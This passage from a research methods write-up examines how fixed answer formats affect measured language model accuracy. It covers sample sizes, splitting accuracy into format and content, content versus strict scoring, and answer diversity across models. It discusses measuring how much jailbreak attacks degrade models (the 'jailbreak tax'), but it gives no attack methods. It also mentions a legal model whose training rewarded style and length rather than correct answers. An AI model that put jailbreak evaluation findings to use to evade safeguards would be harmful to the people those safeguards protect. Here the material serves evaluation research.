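Here n is the number of requests, δ is the difference to detect, and K is the number of answers to each request in each condition. ω² is the variance, across requests, of the true difference between the conditions. σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances among repeated answers to one request within each condition. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

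In one of Miller's examples, ω² is 1/9, repeated answers don't vary, and detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes about 969 questions. In another, ω² is still 1/9 but σ₁² and σ₂² are each 1/6, and raising K from 1 to 10 with 198 questions reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. The table applies the same variances to other differences.

| Difference to detect | Requests, 1 answer each | Requests, 5 answers each | Requests, 10 answers each |
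|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 90 | 35 | 30 |
| 10 points | 350 | 140 | 115 |
| 7 points | 710 | 285 | 230 |
| 3.5 points | 2,850 | 1,140 | 925 |

Zhu and colleagues measured an average loss of 7.1 points in their strongest configuration, though a weak model may lose 20 points under attack. If format caused half of a 7.1-point loss, detecting that effect would take well over a thousand requests, even with five answers to each.

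These numbers are for a single comparison, such as free against fixed format without an attack. Testing whether the template causes a larger loss with an attack than without one involves two such differences, each with its own error. If the errors are independent, the test needs about twice as many requests to detect a gap of the same size. Comparing requests for programs with how-to requests requires enough of each type, so a full experiment can easily need several thousand answers.

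Repeating requests reduces the number of requests needed but increases the total number of answers. To detect a 10-point difference in all four combinations, researchers need about 1,400 answers with one answer per request, but 2,800 with five. If requests are easy to write, writing more of them is more efficient than repeating them, though measuring rigidity still requires some repeats.

Repeating tasks also can't make up for having few of them. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) tested models on 36 programming tasks, 13 times each. Because results on the same task were similar, the 468 comparisons for each model gave only as much information as 38 to 195 independent ones. The smallest detectable difference in correctness ranged from 3 to 21 points, depending on the model.

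*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, keeps all the answers to a question together when it estimates uncertainty. It can also correct for testing many differences at once, which matters if the experiment covers several models and task types. Lowering the sampling temperature is a poor alternative to repeated sampling. In Miller's worked example, it triples the variance between questions.

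### Splitting accuracy into two parts

A fall in accuracy can mean that more answers are wrong or that fewer are in a usable form. If unusable answers count as wrong, the two parts multiply:

accuracy = rate of usable format × accuracy when usable

Sahoo and Shenk applied this split to the legal reasoning model that stopped giving its required closing line. Its training had rewarded style and length but not correct answers. They tested the model, Qwen3-8B, on 320 yes/no questions from 16 legal tasks.

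| | Usable format | Accuracy when usable | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.900 | 0.556 | 0.500 |
| After training | 0.109 | 0.657 | 0.072 |

Changing one factor at a time shows how much each contributed. If only the format rate had changed, overall accuracy would have fallen to 0.109 × 0.556, or about 0.061. If only the accuracy of usable answers had changed, overall accuracy would have risen to 0.900 × 0.657, or about 0.591. The missing closing line therefore accounts for the entire fall in overall accuracy.

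There are too few usable answers to show that the model kept its ability to reason. Only about 35 answers were usable after training, and the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 49% to 79%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. On a smaller set of 84 questions, the accuracy of usable answers fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, but the 20.0% is based on only five answers, one of which was right.

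The usable answers before and after training also came from different questions. After training, 18 of the 35 usable answers came from two of the 16 tasks. With that mix of tasks, the original model's accuracy would have been about 59% instead of 56%, which explains part of the apparent improvement.

The token limit may explain the missing closing lines, rather than the model having learned to avoid answering. Sahoo and Shenk stopped every answer at 256 tokens, in both training and testing, although the reward kept rising with length beyond that point. The average answer grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in the second half, so many answers may have reached the limit before the closing line. Testing the trained model again with a higher limit would show whether it left out the line or was cut off before writing it. The experiment also used only one model and one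 training run, with no jailbreak.

The split is most useful when researchers report it for all four combinations. A formula like the jailbreak tax, which leaves out unusable answers, would have shown an 18% gain for the legal model, even though overall accuracy fell by 86%. The definition of "usable" has to suit the task. For a coding request, it could mean that the answer contains a program, and for a letter, that the answer contains the letter itself.

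### Scoring the content apart from the template

An unusable answer may still contain the right content. Researchers can measure how often this happens by scoring each answer twice, once for content alone and once for both content and form.

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, varied the answer format for models they had damaged on purpose. They degraded eight models in seven ways, including adding random noise, removing layers, and compressing the model with standard methods. They then set 16 short-answer tasks in four formats: choosing from a list, giving the bare answer, putting it in JSON, and writing it twice with a comma between. The design resembles the two-by-two test, with damage in place of an attack.

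At intermediate levels of damage, 83% of the answers marked wrong in the write-it-twice format broke the template, and 79% of those still contained the right answer. About two thirds of the errors in this format were therefore only formatting failures. Among bare answers marked wrong, only 0.2% broke the format. When a damaged model failed a question in the write-it-twice format, it got the same question right as a bare answer 69% of the time. When it failed a question as a bare answer, it got it right in the write-it-twice format only 1–4% of the time.

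The study uses an exponent to describe how steeply each format's score declines. If damage reduces the score for choosing from a list to 90% of its original value, a format with an exponent 2.5 times as large keeps 0.9^2.5, or 77%, of its score. The table shows the results of this calculation for the median exponents under random damage.

| Format | Score kept, strict | Score kept, content only |
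|---|---|---|
| Choosing from a list | 90% | 90% |
| Bare answer | 85% | 86% |
| JSON | 77% | 84% |
| Written twice | 43% | 82% |

Writing the answer twice scores very poorly when judged strictly, but only slightly worse than JSON when judged by content. The amount of markup doesn't explain the strict scores, since JSON has more symbols to get right. Four explanations that Wang and Bagci tested in advance also failed.

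They found a similar pattern in function calling, where a model has to write a command for another program. Format failures made up 68.4% of the errors that the damage caused, and 77.4% of those answers named the right function with the right inputs. They planned this analysis before collecting the data but classified the write-it-twice errors afterwards.

Function calling was one of four longer tasks in the study. The order of fragility among these tasks varied with the kind of damage, and Wang and Bagci limit their main claims to short answers. Jailbroken answers are usually long, and a jailbreak doesn't normally damage the model's weights. Still, the results make it plausible that a model under strain could mishandle a template it normally follows correctly. The four-way test can't rule this out by accuracy alone.

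If an attacked model loses 30 points under strict scoring but only 5 under content scoring, up to 25 points of the loss could come from the form of its answers. If it loses 30 points under both, its answers lack the right content, and repairing the layout would not restore it. The template might still have caused that loss, because a model that fills five steps with general advice may never work out the answer. GPT-5.4 nano did this when a grammar forced it to write XML.

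Content scoring has its own errors. On some tasks, Wang and Bagci marked a response correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it, which can reward a model for mentioning the answer in passing. *The Format Tax* gives an example in which the right answer was −2 and the model mentioned −2 but concluded with 1. A program that searched for the right answer accepted the response, but a language-model judge rejected it.

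Strict programs make the opposite mistake more often. On the mathematics problems in *The Format Tax*, the original scoring program rejected 10.5% of Markdown answers that the judge accepted, compared with 3.3% of free answers. Switching to the judge reduced the average loss from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the apparent loss came from the scoring. On writing tasks, removing the LaTeX markup before judging barely changed the scores, which suggests asking for LaTeX had made the writing itself worse.

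For code, a program could compute a content score by collecting the code from an answer and running the unit tests on it. The strict score still matters, since a user who receives a function in three pieces has to assemble it. Reporting both scores shows how much of the loss is in the content and how much in the presentation.

### Less variety without less correctness

A fixed format can also change which answer a model gives, even when the prompt has no wrong answer. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, sent 44 models 31 short prompts, such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word", and collected four answers to each. He then repeated the prompts, asking for replies in JSON, XML, YAML, CSV or square brackets.

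Parikh measures surprisal, which is higher when fewer of the other models' answers match. An answer that matches half of them scores about 1 bit, and one that matches a quarter scores about 2 bits. JSON lowered the average by 0.22 bits, from 1.80 in plain text to 1.58, and XML lowered it by 0.19 bits. YAML and CSV had no significant effect across the full set of prompts. Square brackets raised the average by 0.13 bits, and Parikh could not establish why.

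"Serendipity", the most common answer to "Pick a word", rose from 41% of answers in plain text to 64% in JSON, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, so JSON mostly increased the share of answers that were already the most common. There were exceptions, including one model that, when asked for a colour, never answered "cerulean" in plain text and always did in JSON.

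The effect varied widely between models. Only six of the 44 changed by more than chance could readily explain when tested individually, all toward more common answers. DeepSeek V3.2's surprisal fell the most, from 2.63 bits to 1.32. Some models' answers appeared to become more unusual only because the other models had moved toward the same answers. In the 36 models that supported it, enforcing the JSON format with software lowered surprisal by just 0.03 bits more than requesting the format did.

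The result concerns similarity between models more than repetition within one, since a model's ratio of different answers to samples fell only from 0.42 to 0.39 in JSON. Parikh also tested only one wording for each format, and another wording might have had a different effect. The study set the format by instruction and measured which answers the models chose, so it gives no evidence that attacks make layouts less varied.

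Low variety is not evidence of lost correctness. "Oak" and "baobab" are equally good answers to "Name a tree", and a model that always chooses "oak" is never wrong. If the question is 7 × 8, ten answers of 56 are all correct despite having no variety, and at most one of ten different answers can be correct.
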